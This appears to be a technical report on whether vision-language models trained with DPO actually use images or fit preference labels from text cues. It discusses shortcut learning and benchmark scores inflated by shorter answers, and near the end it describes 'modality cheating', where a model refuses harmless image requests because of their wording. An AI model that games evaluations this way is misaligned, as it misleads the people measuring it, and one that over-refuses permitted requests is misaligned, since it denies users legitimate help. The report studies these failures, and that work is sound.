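The balance also depends on which part of the margin grows faster. A model might have two adjustable numbers, one for a text habit and one for the use of the image. If a unit change in the text number moves the margin by 3 and a unit change in the image number moves it by 1, gradient descent changes the text number three times as fast, and each unit of that change counts three times as much. The text margin then grows nine times as fast, so when the total margin reaches 3, the text supplies 2.7 of it. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps, would bring the ratio closer to three to one. Text could dominate even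 without saturation, because it widens the margin more easily.

### A perfect fit on the training set

For many datasets, a text-only solution can fit every training pair, including those where the label depended on the image. If each chosen response has a text reward of 2.5 and each rejected response has −2.5, every pair has a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, and the image has no effect. Larger rewards would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

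A model can fit the preference loss from text alone unless the data contain contradictions that only the image resolves. Suppose a second photograph shows a desk with a laptop, a red cup and a mouse. The question and the two responses are the same as before, but now the mouse answer is the chosen one. If the text margin is 2 on the first pair, it must be −2 on the second. Without using the image, the model can't get the average loss below 0.69, which it reaches when both margins are zero.

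*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes the same conflict in text-only DPO, where groups of people disagree about the same two responses and their loss terms offset each other. In training runs on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, the reward margin rose for the majority's preferences but stayed negative and kept falling for the minority's.

A text-only fit fails if the same pair of responses has opposite labels for different images. Because the implicit reward scores each response separately, the fit also fails if, for one question, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A across different images. These conflicts are uncommon among long free-form responses, which rarely repeat word for word and mostly appear in only a few pairs. But a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a mouse on the desk?" has the same two answers for every photograph, so if half the desks have a mouse, no text-only reward can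 do better than chance. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* deliberately builds such contradictions into its training data by pairing each slide with a second real slide that has the opposite finding.

Training does not necessarily find the perfect text-only fit described above, which is essentially a lookup table that the model would have to memorize. Bunny was trained on each of its 10,000 pairs only three times, so it probably memorized some of them at most.

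More likely, the model fits the loss through a pattern that holds across many pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied text-only DPO on data where one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. Training on this data raised the reward margin and accuracy without a matching improvement in the model, although in theory the data should give a preference signal similar to a judge's ranking of responses from many models. This suggests that DPO was fitting traces of which model wrote each response. By the same logic, pairs produced by a single editing procedure, such as those in POVID, should be easier to fit from text than pairs in VLFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of 12 models.

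### The best solution on all possible data

A model that memorizes the training set would do badly on new pairs, so the loss averaged over every pair the labelling process could produce is a fairer test of what DPO aims for.

Suppose the text predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and the text and image together predict it 95% of the time, with the same reliability on every pair. A text-only model does best with a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in favour of the likelier response. Its average loss is

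$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

A model that also uses the image minimizes its loss at a margin of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, where the loss is about 0.20 nats per pair. This is 0.30 nats below the lowest loss a text-only model can reach.

| Text alone predicts the label | Text and image predict it | Best loss from text | Best loss from both | Value of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
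| 50% | 95% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last column shows how much information the image adds about the label once the text is known, which is never negative. So with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the answer, minimizing the DPO loss requires using the image wherever it helps to predict the label. In the bottom row it doesn't help, so the minimum loss is the same with or without the image.

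The 80% case also shows that saturation requires a nearly perfect fit from text. At the best text-only solution, the gradient weight is 0.2 for pairs the text gets right and 0.8 for pairs it gets wrong. The average is still 0.32, and half of it comes from the fifth of the pairs that the text gets wrong. On those pairs, the image can move the model towards the correct response. This effect disappears only if the model also fits those pairs from text, which is possible with a finite training set but not with an unlimited one.

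Wang and colleagues attributed their result to a "systematic gap between the theoretical expectations and practical implementations" of DPO. The practical loss is the same formula as the theoretical one, although their wording suggests otherwise. It includes the image in all four probabilities, and its ideal solution uses the image. If a model neglects images, the likelier causes are that the training set is finite and that the text is easier to learn from. The phrase is fair if it refers to the gap between the best solution and the one that training reaches. On that reading, their claim that DPO "may prioritize language-only preferences" describes the training process rather than the objective.

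A result on reward models, which score responses directly, supports this reading. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on vision-language preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but gave more weight to pairs that a text-only reward model got wrong. Average accuracy on preference datasets not used for training rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The loss was otherwise unchanged, so the earlier weakness must have had a lot to do with which pairs dominated training.

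Even the ideal DPO solution can still favour the rejected response, because DPO fits changes relative to the reference model. With 95% reliable labels at $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal change is about 29 nats in favour of the chosen response. If the reference model started out favouring the rejected response by 35 nats, the ideal solution would still favour it by about 6. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes this kind of failure, where the loss falls while the model still ranks the wrong response higher, and adds that the gradient weakens as the model approaches the point where the ranking would flip. In a vision-language model with a strong language prior, this could look like neglect of the image even if the model's use of the image had improved.

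### Published theory on easy and hard features

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for what happens in neural networks generally when an easy signal stops a harder one from being learned. In its example, every item in a class has feature 1 and only some also have feature 2, though either feature is enough to identify the class. After training, the network has low confidence on an item with only feature 2, because feature 1 had already made the loss small.

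*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more detailed account. In one experiment, a small network separates two groups of points on a plane. When the groups are tangled, it uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. When a slight shift lets a straight line separate them, it uses only the horizontal position. Longer training, other optimizers and standard regularizers don't help.

The accompanying theorem concerns two features that overlap in the training examples. If feature 1 is already stronger than feature 2, increasing its strength reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The theorem uses the logistic loss, which has the same form as DPO's loss, with the reward margin in place of the network's output times the label. If text is feature 1 and the image is feature 2, the theorem suggests that the trained model would tend to neglect the image.

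The theorem rests on assumptions that a vision-language model meets only loosely. It assumes that the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters and that there are just two features, and its result holds at the end of training under weight decay. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a large model, which is arguably closer to the linear case than training from scratch. But three epochs of DPO may stop well before the endpoint the theorem describes.

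The same paper notes that starvation can be harmless, or even useful, when the dominant feature works equally well in training and testing. This could matter for hallucination benchmarks. If shorter answers contain fewer errors in both the preference data and the benchmark, a model that learned only to write shorter answers would score better without learning anything about images.

*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between features that a network can learn from one input alone and "paired features", which it can learn only from both inputs together. Whether a response fits its picture is a paired feature, because a sentence such as "there is a book on the desk" can't be judged without the picture. In the paper's proof, the network learns the most reliable features first and stops when it makes no more training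 errors. If text features alone are enough to remove those errors, it never learns the paired features.

The proof assumes that learning order, though other research on neural networks supports it. The main result also concerns a different loss. Du and colleagues show that joint training can leave a single input poorly learned. An encoder for motion in video reached 48% accuracy when trained jointly by a simple method and 75% when trained alone. They set visual question answering aside because measuring one input's accuracy makes little sense there. On some categories of video with sound, joint training beat the sum of the two single-input accuracies, so networks do learn paired features when those are useful enough.

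*Modality Competition* (2022) proves a related result for networks that combine their inputs at a late stage, where the best single-input network can outperform the joint one. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) tested the idea by training many networks on two inputs, which were identical in some datasets. On every task, many of the networks relied on one input and ignored the other. When the inputs were identical, this neglect can't be explained by one input being less informative.

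None of these results covers DPO on a model like LLaVA, which starts with a fully trained language model and feeds it image features from the first layer. If anything, that starting point should favour the text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compared training a model on language, image understanding and image generation together with training on them one after another. All six sequential orders did worse than joint training on visual tasks, and replaying a little of the earlier data helped only slightly. LLaVA learned language first and images later, so its image pathway may well be the weaker one when DPO begins. Li and colleagues add that an image contains much more fine detail than a few sentences of text, which could make image features slower to learn.

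### Why text-only training changes answers about images

The same language model computes $\pi(y\mid m,q)$ and $\pi(y\mid q)$. In LLaVA, each layer applies the same weights to every input position, whether or not the input includes image vectors. Image-removed DPO changes these weights, so it also changes the model's answers when it has an image.

Li and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets with the images removed, then tested them with the images restored. Accuracy averaged only 1.4 points below that of models trained and tested with images. The drop was 2.8 points for models trained with images and tested without them. These models only rank responses, so the figures do not measure how text-only training changes the answers a model writes.

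Xie and colleagues found that the text-only gap grew by 7.58 nats during DPO training, although every training example included an image. They found this drift large enough to matter in practice. Their own method needs an estimate of what the model would do without the image, and it worked slightly better on most measures when they took that estimate from the frozen starting model instead of the model being trained.

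Text-only training can make answers fit the picture better without improving the model's use of the picture. Suppose that for the desk photograph, Bunny's language prior favours "mouse" over "book" by 3 nats, while the image favours "book" by 2. The net preference is 1 nat for "mouse", so the model picks it 73% of the time when choosing between the two. If image-removed DPO then weakens the prior to 1 nat and the image's contribution stays at 2, the net preference becomes 1 nat for "book", and the model picks "book" 73% of the time.

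Weakening the language prior helps only up to a point. If training overshoots and the prior comes to favour "book" by 3 nats, the model will tend to say "book" about a desk that has only a mouse. On a benchmark where the prior is usually wrong, such as MMHal-Bench, weakening it would look like progress, and the score would not show whether the model had overshot.

### Equal scores from different solutions

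Even if a larger test confirmed that ordinary and image-removed DPO score the same, the two models may not have learned the same text habits. Ordinary DPO could also have improved its model's use of images, while image-removed DPO could have reached the same score by making its model more cautious.

The DPO loss does not require a model to use the image. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the loss controls the gap between two responses but not where the probability goes. In Pythia-410M, a small text-only model, the chosen and rejected responses could both become less likely while the gap between them widened. Two models trained on the same data can therefore lower the same loss in quite different ways.

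The two explanations make different predictions, which experimenters could check on the same pair of trained models:

| Measurement | Both models learned the same text habits | Ordinary DPO also improved image use |
|---|---|---|
| Which AMBER images improve | Mostly the same ones | Often different ones |
| Reward margin when a wrong image replaces the correct one | Barely changes in either model | Falls more in the model trained with images |
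| ViLP items where the image contradicts the expected answer | Similar small changes | Ordinary DPO gains more |
| Object coverage | Changes by a similar amount | May fall further after image-removed DPO |

The reward-margin test is probably the most useful. It needs no judge or generated text, only the probabilities that each model assigns to the same responses under two images. It also avoids the problem of zeroed features, since both images are real photographs. The test should use pairs that neither model trained on, because a model could have memorized its training pairs.

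Li and colleagues used another check that would work here. They trained a text-only reward model and split the pairs in a different dataset by whether it got them right. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This suggests that the two models had learned much the same thing, though some of those pairs may have been harder for any model. For ordinary DPO, the check would take around 2,000 held-out pairs. An accuracy near 80% would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points, small enough to detect differences that 96 questions could not.

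## How well preference labels can be predicted without the image

Image-removed DPO can learn from preference labels only if the question and the two responses help predict them. The most direct way to measure this is to train a model to predict the label from the text and check its accuracy on new pairs. Li and colleagues trained text-only reward models on three datasets, including VLFeedback, the source of Bunny's training pairs. The models were at least 85% accurate on all three.

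### Reward models with and without images

They started from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The model scores each response separately and predicts that the higher-scoring one was preferred, so chance accuracy is 50%. They froze the vision encoder and trained the rest for one epoch. For testing, they held out 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 each from POVID and RLHF-V, with no images shared between the training and test data. They removed the images from training, from testing, or from both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

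| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A model that never had access to images did almost as well as one that had them throughout. The difference was six pairs out of 400 on RLHF-V and two on POVID. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a real benefit of a few points from the images would also be easy to miss.

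The model in the last row was trained most like ordinary DPO, which also uses images. On VLFeedback, removing the images at test time lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points, so it had learned something from them, but it still predicted the preferred response in 82.5% of pairs without them.

The results also fit the expectation that preference labels are easier to predict from text when all the pairs come from a single editing procedure. In POVID, the text alone is enough to identify the edited answer almost every time. People edited the answers in RLHF-V, and text-only accuracy there is no higher than on VLFeedback, which involves no editing. Perhaps people's corrections leave fewer clues in the text than mistakes inserted by a model.

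If every pair is equally predictable, these accuracies can be converted into the loss values of the previous section. On VLFeedback, the lowest possible loss is about 0.42 nats for a text-only model that is right 85.4% of the time, and 0.38 for a model with images that is right 87.1% of the time. Adding the image therefore lowers the minimum loss by about 0.03 nats per pair, a tenth of the reduction in the earlier example, where accuracy was 80% with text alone and 95% with both.

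The small gain in accuracy from adding images measures how much this reward model learned from them, and the images could contain more information. If the model came to rely on text cues early in training and made little use of the images, its accuracy would be close to the text-only model's even on pairs where the image determines which response is better. Text-only accuracy is also a lower bound on how well text can predict the labels, since a better model might predict them more accurately.

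### Accuracy on the other datasets

The text cues were specific to each dataset. Li and colleagues also tested every reward model on the other two datasets. These are the results, in percent, for models trained and tested with images.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

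Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. The POVID model had the largest gap, with a perfect score on its own kind of data and about chance accuracy on RLHF-V. Text-only models also transferred poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained with images also learn text shortcuts that hold only within one dataset.

Size explains little of the difference between datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions, compared with 16,000 for POVID and 5,000 for RLHF-V. Cutting it to 3,000 only lowered accuracy on VLFeedback from 87.1% to 86.3%, and average accuracy on the other two datasets from 79.3% to 78.8%.

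Poor transfer could also result from the datasets' different judges. GPT-4V ranked four responses to each prompt in VLFeedback, while people corrected factual errors in RLHF-V, and the two methods may favor different qualities. A reward model that had learned VLFeedback's preferences perfectly, using the images, might still do badly on RLHF-V. The split by text-only success, described in the previous section, is better evidence for shortcuts. The model with images was 14.2 to 57.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right, depending on the training and test datasets.

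Li and colleagues also let the model divide each image into more sub-images, which gives it finer detail. Accuracy on the training dataset's test pairs stayed flat, as expected if the model can predict those labels without looking closely at the images. Accuracy on other datasets improved for the POVID and RLHF-V models, though raising the maximum from six sub-images to 12 hardly reduced their dependence on text.

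### What the text gives away

Response length is the obvious cue that text-only models could use to predict the labels. The chosen response is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the longer response on RLHF-V, or the shorter one on POVID, would be right about 68% of the time. The text-only models did far better than that, and their accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that chosen and rejected responses had equal lengths overall.

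The transfer results also show that the VLFeedback model can't have relied mainly on length. It got 89.5% on POVID, even though the longer response usually wins in one dataset and the shorter one in the other.

In POVID, Li and colleagues identified a more specific cue. Inserting a hallucination often adds a detail that the question did not call for. In the desk example, the rejected answer might become "A laptop, a red cup and a mouse, next to a softly glowing lamp." A model could learn to score such additions lower without checking the image for a lamp. When the researchers slightly reworded both responses in one example to break the pattern, the models with and without images both scored the wrong response higher. This single constructed example shows only that the failure can happen.

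Some text cues in preference data are legitimate. A response that answers the question clearly may deserve to win whatever the image shows. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that text-only preference data is useful for training multimodal reward models, which makes sense if part of what people want from a response has nothing to do with the image. DPO can fit legitimate and accidental text preferences equally well without images, so the distinction hardly matters for an image-removal test. However, removing every text cue from the data would also remove some of what the judges cared about.

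### Reweighting the pairs

The correction that Li and colleagues propose trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. Each pair's weight in the first model's loss depends on how badly the text-only model does on it:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is the loss of the model with images. If the text-only model is at chance (loss 0.69) and the model with images is confident and right (0.05), the weight is 0.93. If both are confident and right, it is 0.5. If the text-only model is confident and right and the model with images is at chance, the weight falls to 0.07 and the pair has little effect on training.

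The gain on datasets not used for training was 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion model and 10.4 for the 8-billion model. Accuracy on the training dataset's own test pairs fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. One would expect a small loss there from a model that stops using some cues that are reliable in that dataset.

The gain might come partly from information in the images that standard training had left unused and partly from spending less training on easy pairs, which could improve transfer whether or not images are involved. A run that reweighted pairs by general difficulty, without using a text-only model, would help separate the two explanations.

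They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses that InternVL2-8B generated for each question. The scores below are on MMHal-V, a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also receives the image. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 3.26.

| Reward model trained on | Standard training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 3.70 | 3.74 |
| POVID | 3.43 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 3.55 | 3.61 |

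MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the improvements of 0.04 and 0.06 can't be distinguished from noise, and 0.28 is borderline. The standard column is more relevant to DPO. The VLFeedback reward model could reproduce most of its labels without images, yet choosing responses with it raised the score by 0.44. So a preference signal that is mostly predictable from text can still reduce measured hallucination. The reward model had the images when it chose, though, so the gain may not have come from the part of the signal that text predicts.

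Rewards that rely heavily on text can also reduce performance. Selection by the standard RLHF-V model lowered the score on MM-Vet, the general visual reasoning benchmark, from 43.4 to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

### The likelihood gap before and after DPO

Reward models show what can be learned from preference labels, but a DPO run might not learn it. Xie and colleagues measured the DPO model directly, using the log-probability gap between accurate and hallucinated responses.

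Before preference training, the distribution of this gap across pairs had the same shape whether the model received the image or zeros in its place. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the language prior dominates the model's preferences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens. If the accurate response is ten tokens longer and each token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, the extra tokens contribute about −10 to the gap with or without the image. Differences in length and wording spread the gaps over tens of nats, while the image may affect the probabilities of only a few words. The two distributions could look alike even if the model uses the image well to predict those words.

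Changes during training are more informative because they exclude the starting differences. The table shows how much the gap grew, in nats, after ordinary DPO and after V-DPO, the paper's method, which adds a term for how much the image changes the probability of a response. The first row repeats the figures from the previous section.

| Pairs and training | With image | With zeros | Part due to the image |
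|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, one image: ordinary DPO | 18.54 | 7.58 | 11.25 |
| Two responses, one image: V-DPO | 19.17 | 6.35 | 11.10 |
| One response, two images: DPO | 9.37 | 0 | 9.37 |
| One response, two images: V-DPO | 11.01 | 0 | 11.01 |

The zeros in the lower half are there by construction. Both sides of those pairs have the same text, so the text-only gap cannot change.

Xie and colleagues interpret the drop from 7.58 to 6.35 nats as reduced reliance on the language prior. But the two parts again don't add up to the total. In the V-DPO row they fall short by 1.72 nats, so the measurement error is at least as large as the 1.23-nat improvement.

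It is unclear which pairs the plots show and whether the model had trained on them, which affects how to interpret the text part. Xie and colleagues trained on RLHF-V and on their own synthetic pairs. For the synthetic pairs, a language model proposed an odd replacement for something in a photograph, and an image generator painted it in. One example shows a couple cutting a pile of rocks with a kitchen knife. The chosen answer is "A pile of rocks" and the rejected answer is "A cake".

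The design forces the model away from the answer the question suggests, which is sensible if the aim is to weaken language priors. But it also seems to create a new text cue. If the stranger answer is nearly always right, a model can fit the labels by preferring strange answers. Nobody appears to have tested how well text alone predicts the labels on these pairs, but it should predict them quite well if this reasoning is right.

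### Length and wording in five datasets

Style is another cue that a model can read from text. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) compared five preference datasets by the difference in token length between the chosen and rejected responses, and by edit distance, the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.

The paper's own dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs. GPT-4o made each rejected response by changing only the relevant words of a correct answer, such as the stated number of planes in a picture. HA-DPO is an earlier set of hallucination pairs. RLAIF-V and CSR use feedback from open models on the responses those models generate.

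| Dataset | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer | Average length difference (tokens) | Edit distance (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 21% | 79% | 3 | 6 |
| POVID | 24% | 76% | 16 | 30 |
| HA-DPO | 41% | 59% | 18 | 49 |
| RLAIF-V | 45% | 55% | 15 | 62 |
| CSR | 38% | 62% | 27 | 97 |

VaPR does far better than the other four datasets in the last two columns, and Wadhawan and colleagues argue that its pairs leave DPO little to exploit except content. But a difference predicts the label well when it runs in the same direction from pair to pair, and its size is a poor guide to that. RLAIF-V's responses differ by 62 words on average, yet the rejected one is longer in only 55% of pairs, so length barely predicts the label. In VaPR the rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, the most lopsided split of the five.

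That 79% probably overstates the length cue. The two percentages add up to 100 for every dataset, so one column must include the pairs of equal length. Many of the pairs in VaPR's 79% are presumably equal in length, since their average difference is only one token and an edit such as "four planes" to "six planes" doesn't change the length. Still, a consistent difference of one token is as useful to a classifier as a difference of thirty.

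Even with style cues removed, plausibility can still help predict the label. Photographs mostly show ordinary things, and an editor told to make an answer wrong will often make it less ordinary. In one VaPR pair, the black couches in a living room become orange, and someone who had never seen the picture would guess black. VaPR did keep a running list of the most frequently used wrong colours and numbers so that GPT-4o couldn't keep reusing them, and it balanced the yes-or-no questions so that each answer was correct half the time.

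Wadhawan and colleagues also tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, while training LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO. It quickly reached 100% on POVID but rose more slowly on VaPR and never reached 100% there. They suggest that the POVID model was overfitting to length and style. Their runs included images, so we can't tell from the curve alone which cue the model used. The text-only reward model's 99.5% on POVID makes their explanation more believable, since it shows that those pairs can be told apart without images. But that result came from a different model, and the fast rise could also reflect visible errors that were easy to learn.

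### The pairs Bunny trained on

There is no published text-only accuracy for the pairs in the Bunny experiment. The nearest figure is the 85.4% for VLFeedback, which covers the whole dataset, with questions from several sources. Bunny's 10,000 pairs all had questions from LLaVA's synthetic instruction set, and those pairs could be easier or harder to judge from text. InternVL2-8B is also larger than Bunny. The smaller number of pairs probably isn't an obstacle, because the reward model lost little accuracy when trained on only 3,000 instructions.

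For RLHF-V, preference labels were predicted correctly without the image 85.5% of the time. A short search found no such measurement for RLAIF-V, only data on length and edit distance, which don't show how often a text-only model would guess the label.

If the 85.4% figure roughly carries over, image-removed DPO on Bunny had plenty of signal to fit, so its benchmark score is not surprising. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs may still have learned mostly from the images, because a reward model can pick up any cue that separates the responses, while a DPO run as short as Bunny's may learn only some of those cues.

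Following a text cue that predicts the labels does not necessarily reduce hallucination. Chosen responses in VLFeedback are somewhat longer on average, so a model that learned only to write longer answers would fit some of the labels but have more chances to name an object that isn't in the image. A text cue can explain a benchmark gain only if following it improves the benchmark score.

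## What trained models do with the image, and what the scores reward

Hallucination benchmarks can reward habits that a model could learn without images. The simplest is to mention fewer things.

### Fewer objects, fewer errors

Suppose annotators have listed 14 objects in a photograph of a desk. One caption names 10 objects, and 3 of them are not in the photograph. Its object-level CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are false, is 30%. A shorter caption names 6 objects with 1 mistake, so its CHAIR is 17%. The shorter caption scores better on CHAIR, but it correctly names only 5 of the 14 listed objects, against 7 for the longer one, so its object coverage is 36% rather than 50%. Someone who wanted to know what was on the desk might prefer the longer caption.

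A model could make this change just by learning to stop sooner, which needs no image, but that would show up in AMBER's coverage figure. Wang and colleagues report coverage and CHAIR for two models, comparing ordinary DPO with their mDPO loss, which adds an image contrast. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for two more models. Its loss, also called CHiP, combines an image contrast with extra weight on the words that differ between the two responses.

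Coverage and CHAIR together also give a rough count of false objects. If a model mentions $C$ of every 100 annotated objects and a share $h$ of everything it mentions is false, the number of false mentions is about

$$C\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}$$

For Bunny before preference training, this is 75.6 × 0.098/0.902, or about 8.2. The estimate is approximate because AMBER averages CHAIR over responses.

| Model and training | Real objects mentioned, per 100 annotated | False objects mentioned, per 100 annotated (estimate) | Descriptions with a hallucination |
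|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, base | 75.6 | 8.2 | 64.9% |
| Bunny-3B, ordinary DPO | 74.1 | 6.4 | 58.9% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 67.4 | 3.5 | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, base | 51.8 | 4.1 | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO | 55.1 | 3.8 | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 52.4 | 2.4 | 24.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, base | 61.0 | 5.5 | 48.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, ordinary DPO | 61.0 | 3.8 | 38.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHiP | 57.8 | 2.2 | 24.5% |
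| Muffin-13B, base | 48.3 | 4.2 | 32.1% |
| Muffin-13B, ordinary DPO | 46.9 | 3.1 | 26.5% |
| Muffin-13B, CHiP | 45.3 | 2.1 | 17.6% |

If Bunny had left out objects at random, it would have dropped about nine real objects for every false one. With ordinary DPO, it dropped only 1.5 real objects and about 2 false ones. With mDPO, it dropped 8.2 real objects and 4.7 false ones, so part of its lower hallucination rate came from naming fewer objects. Wang and colleagues call the drop in coverage minor given the other gains, which is fair if a false object does more harm than two missing ones.

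After ordinary DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers mentioned more real objects than before, and LLaVA-1.6-7B's mentioned the same number with about 30% fewer false ones. Brevity therefore can't explain these results, although other text habits might, such as mentioning a mouse less often in any answer about a desk.

AMBER's Cog metric measures how far the objects a model falsely reports overlap with those people would expect in the scene. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered Cog from 4.1 to 2.3, about as far as mDPO did (2.4). A language prior would cause a model to report expected but absent objects, so the model could plausibly reduce these errors by changing that prior alone. On Bunny, however, ordinary DPO lowered Cog only from 6.0 to 4.8, while mDPO lowered it to 2.4.

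### Judges and questions that need no image

GPT-4 judges MMHal-Bench responses using a list of objects instead of the image, so it can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one missing from the list. If the annotators left out the lamp on the desk, a response that correctly mentions the lamp may lose marks, while a more cautious response that omits it would not.

Fu and colleagues found that incomplete annotations made GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations on this benchmark, so they also asked people to compare responses from LLaVA-1.6-7B after ordinary DPO and after CHiP. Of the 96 pairs, the raters judged 61 (63.5%) equal and preferred CHiP in 23 (24%), leaving 12 (12.5%) for ordinary DPO. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Bunny, in which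 experts preferred the ordinary DPO response to the mDPO one on only 11% of questions.

A question can also give away its own answer. On ViLP's Prior items with the distractor facts included, GPT-4o got 92% right without images, and Luo and colleagues report 91% with them, so the images did not help. With neither images nor facts, its accuracy fell to 71%. On the 600 items where the image contradicts the question, GPT-4o got none right without images and 397 right with them. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of Prior-type items would barely depend on whether a model uses images. Many benchmark questions about ordinary photographs are probably of this type.

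Scores can also reward the format of an answer, such as the single word ViLP asks for. Image-DPO, the image-contrast method of Luo and colleagues, raised the score of the model Cambrian-8B on the 600 contradicting items from 8.67% to 20.83%. Before training, however, Cambrian-8B had ignored the one-word instruction in 62% of cases. Luo and colleagues checked those failures by hand and judged 59% of them correct in context, which would put its accuracy at 47.92%. The score therefore partly measures instruction following, and some of the gain may have come from shorter answers rather than better use of the image.

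### Questions with false premises

One of MMHal-Bench's eight categories consists of adversarial questions that assume something the picture doesn't show, such as "What colour is the mouse on the desk?" when there is no mouse. A good answer points out the mistake. These questions test image use better than most, because their wording suggests the wrong answer.

Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 on these questions before preference training, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The table converts the scores Wang and colleagues report into total points, out of 72 for the 12 questions in each category.

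| Category | Base | Ordinary DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| Attribute | 47 | 39 | 37 |
| Comparison | 26 | 17 | 24 |
| Counting | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Relation | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Environment | 27 | 51 | 49 |
| Holistic | 21 | 21 | 26 |
| Other | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Total | 203 | 219 | 284 |

Ordinary DPO gained 8 points on the 12 false-premise questions, which could be two answers going from 0 to 4. If the standard deviation is 2, as assumed earlier, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.58 points per question. The gain averages 0.67 points per question, barely more than one standard error. mDPO beat ordinary DPO by 2.67 points per question, more than four standard errors, so that gap is unlikely to be noise even with so few questions. It accounts for 32 of the 65 points by which mDPO beat ordinary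 DPO overall.

Ordinary DPO may have left Bunny ignoring the picture, and mDPO may have fixed this. But a model could also do well on false-premise questions by learning to dispute whatever the question says, which doesn't require the image. That habit would hurt it on questions with true premises, and Bunny's score on attribute questions did fall from 47 to 37 with mDPO. However, ordinary DPO caused most of that drop, and mDPO improved scores on counting and relation questions, where disputing the premise would not help. Asking the same 12 questions about pictures in which the premise is true would show which explanation is right.

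Besides the image contrast, mDPO adds an anchor term to the loss, which pushes the model to keep the chosen response at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Without the image contrast, the overall MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.96 to 2.36, and without the anchor it fell to 2.50, so the two seem to work together. Wang and colleagues break the scores down by category only for the full loss, so it isn't clear how much of the false-premise gain comes from the contrast.

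### Refusals that follow the wording

Safety training is another case where models can follow the question instead of the picture. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, took ten unsafe requests that a vision-language model had handled correctly and replaced each image with a harmless one. For a request asking how to transport "these items" from the Mexican border to the United States, they replaced a picture of drugs with one of a suitcase. The model should have helped with the harmless versions, but its pass rate dropped by 50% because it kept treating them as unsafe. The researchers call this "modality cheating".

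The test used only ten requests, all of which the model had previously got right, so any instability in its answers could only lower the rate. The test shows a weakness that DPO might make worse or better, but not that DPO causes it, because the model had not yet been trained with DPO.

Their training data probably contains a signal that a model can learn from the text alone. They started from a text-only dataset in which people had chosen the more harmless of two responses, found a picture of something mentioned in each request, and rewrote the request to leave out its name. The people who chose never saw the pictures. A model could fit many of their choices by learning to prefer cautious responses.

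Their method, blind preference optimization, adds to each pair a second rejected response that the reference model writes with the image removed. The loss scores all the responses with the image present, so in this report's terms it is an ordinary DPO loss with an extra source of rejected responses, not an image-removal test.

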